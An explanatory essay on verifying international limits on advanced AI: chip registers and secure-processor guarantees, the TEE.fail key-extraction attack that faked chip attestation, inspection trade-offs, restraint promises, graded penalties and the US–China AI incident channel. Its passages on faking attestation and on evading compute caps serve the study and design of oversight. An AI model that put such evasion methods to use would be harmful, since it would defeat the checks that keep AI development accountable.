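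Some of the missing computing power may be abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A register that listed only the country where a chip was located would not show who was using it. The US government was also investigating possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China is developing its own chips, which a register based on American sales records would also miss.

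Even a complete register shows only how much computing power a party has. The party can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer questions from customers.

### Chips that prove or restrict their own use

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to show what a chip is doing as well as where it is. James Petrie and other researchers have proposed a design in which a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip and observes the instructions and data that pass through. It can count operations or record which program is running. It then signs a short report with a secret key, and an inspector can verify the signature without seeing the program.

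The same processor could enforce a rule, perhaps by requiring a licence for a fixed number of operations and stopping the chip when they run out. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about 12 days. The processor could also limit how fast chips exchange data with chips outside their group, which would make it hard to combine many small groups into one large training run. If somebody opened the casing, the processor would erase its key.

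Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce signed evidence of their identity and the basic software they run. But no chipmaker is known to sell the complete system, and existing protections are too weak to stop a determined owner. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment worth less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could fake evidence that Nvidia chips were running in a protected mode. The protections were never meant to resist somebody with physical access to the machine, and the party most likely to cheat on a treaty would have that access.

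Older chips would also lack the new processor. If the number of chips in the world doubled every year and every new one had the processor, they would still make up an eighth of the total after three years. Inspectors would have to track the old chips in other ways.

A chip that can enforce a rule might also serve as a weapon. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track or disable its H20 chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. A state that suspected a hidden switch would be unlikely to accept a rival's word that the secure processor only verified a treaty. Both sides would need to examine the design and take apart finished chips chosen at random.

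### When inspection makes a state less secure

Katzke and Futerman expected superintelligence to be easier to inspect than most weapons. But inspection can reveal weaknesses as well as cheating. Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), and it may be just as serious for data centres as for weapons.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had to visit Iraqi military sites to find out whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons. Those visits could also help the United States learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. A government that expects such spying may obstruct inspectors even when it has few banned weapons left to hide.

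For data centres, the trade-off depends on what an inspector needs to know:

| Kind of inspection | What it shows about compliance | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | The approximate size of the data centre | Little that a rival cannot already see |
| Counting chips on site | How much computing power there is | The building's layout and weak points |
| Signed reports from chips | How large each training run is | The timing and scale of secret projects |
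| Reading code and testing the model | How the model was made and what it can do | Algorithms, military uses and perhaps the weights |

A cap on computing power may need only the inspections in the first three rows. These reveal some information useful for sabotage, but mostly about buildings that a rival could find anyway. A limit on capability needs the inspections in the last row. An inspector who gets access to a model might copy it, which is not possible for an inspector measuring a missile. Capability tests can restrict more ways around a limit than a cap on computing power does, but they are much harder for one state to accept from another.

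Inspectors can verify a good deal without examining every project. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to show that each record came from a permitted training run. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. However, inspectors could only sample chips they knew about.

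Two states could also test a model inside a sealed computer that both had examined, and receive only a pass or fail result. This might solve much of Coe and Vaynman's problem if both states trusted the computer, but TEE.fail suggests that they should not yet.

### A promise not to exploit a lead

Inspection can show that a leading state is complying today, but its rival may still fear how the state would use its advantage if the agreement failed, especially when the breakout time is short. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to do so easily. They see such a promise as a way to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

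Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might not believe the promise. First, the balance of power might shift so far that today's penalties no longer mattered. Suppose the United States would lose 50 in reputation by breaking the promise but gain 1,000 by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and break it. Second, American intentions might change, because a new president can take office or power may change what the current one wants.

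A public promise works by increasing the penalty for breaking it, and here the penalty may be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Other countries normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to endanger its rivals' survival even if it wanted to. Such a guarantee could in principle outlast a change of power or of president. The options they consider for today include diplomacy, new government procedures and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models behave. Mechanisms that rely on future technology are more speculative.

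The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because a rival will be uncertain about much else. Suppose that China sees a 50% chance that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy China's government. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that the United States destroys China's government. If China would attack only when that chance was above 6%, the United States would have to reduce the third probability from 40% to less than 24%. If China were certain of the first two, the third would have to be less than 6%.

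Restraint is therefore easiest to demonstrate early, while rivals still doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. It may also need to last only until they expect to catch up. Patell and Guest acknowledge that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility. An agreement not to build the system would then offer more reassurance, because it would not depend on how anyone used the system.

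What private companies do would also affect how credible the promise was. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power. If a government promised restraint while its companies raced ahead, its rivals might pay more attention to the companies than to the promise.

### How to respond to probing

A developer that wants to test an agreement will probably start with a small violation, such as reporting a training run two weeks late or exceeding a cap by 1%, rather than by building a forbidden model. If the only penalty is to end the agreement, the other parties will hesitate to impose it, since they would lose the whole limit over a trivial breach.

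An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. The severe penalty costs the violator 100. The percentages are the violator's own estimates of the chance that the others will carry out each penalty:

| Breach | Gain to the violator | Expected loss under one severe penalty | Expected loss under graded penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | 2 | 1% of 100 = 1 | 80% of 3 = 2.4 |
| Run slightly above the cap | 10 | 8% of 100 = 8 | 80% of 15 = 12 |
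| Forbidden model | 60 | 80% of 100 = 80 | 80% of 100 = 80 |

Both systems deter developers from building the forbidden model, but only graded penalties deter smaller breaches, which can add up. Thomas Schelling wrote about "salami tactics", in which a party makes a series of gains, each too small to seem worth a fight. A developer that went 1% over a cap in the first month, and then 1% over its previous level each month, would be almost 13% above the cap after a year.

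Severe penalties are also dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If they carry out 50 inspections a year and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agreement that ended at the first apparent breach would probably not survive its first year, even if everybody complied. A graded system could begin with a private question, then move to an extra inspection, a public finding, a temporary loss of chips and finally sanctions.

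The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations often punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more heavily. That is encouraging, though villagers can usually see who is taking too much water. People can also come to treat a small fine as a price. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they had paid for the extra time. Penalties for AI developers should therefore rise with each violation and take away whatever the violator gained, for instance by making a company stop using a model it trained above the cap.

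Graded responses to violations of Cold War arms treaties have both succeeded and failed. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. It stayed in the treaty but declared the radar a violation and refused to sign further agreements on strategic arms until the Soviet Union tore it down. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Pressure on Russia over its alleged breach of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not work, and the United States left that treaty five years after first publicly accusing Russia. Graded responses seem to work best when the violator still wants something from the other side.

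Some provocations will break no rule because they happen in a less restricted area. Channels for discussing incidents can help keep these from escalating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and their naval officers then met every year to discuss dangerous encounters. The two navies kept spying on each other, but more safely. However, a channel doesn't help if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon.

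Parties can also extend a limit to the area that rivals are exploiting, as the naval powers did with cruisers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did this more recently. After a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in England in March 2018, they voted in November 2019 to add such agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI ability by two-thirds each year, the requirement would fall about twelvefold in 27 months.

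An AI agreement could let a technical committee add a new training method to the list within 60 days unless the parties voted against it. Acting quickly would discourage companies from developing ways round the limit, as well as closing off those already in use. If a way round the limit costs a company $60 million to develop and earns $10 million a month, it makes a profit only if it stays legal for more than six months. A company that expected the committee to act in four months would not develop it. But the committee might also frighten companies away from harmless research, so its powers should cover only methods that bring the forbidden ability closer.

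### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China have not agreed on a limit that either could inspect. Their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American warnings about runaway AI as almost theoretical and complained about export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". In November 2024 the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

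Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks in 2026 by alarming both governments. In September, around a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Because the summit produced no formal AI agreement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) emphasizes getting the two sides into the habit of talking.

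A channel needs rules about when to use it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He points out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without domestic reporting, Washington or Beijing might learn of an incident only after the other had noticed it.

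In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave more details of the dialogue, which is to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither who would staff the channel nor what steps would follow an alert was public.

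Trump and Xi met again that week in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is unclear what either army would have to change or how the other could check. Reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a session of the dialogue.

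Bessent also said the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Washington had tightened restrictions on remote access to chips only days before. The dialogue might still help keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it gives neither government a way to find out what the other is building.
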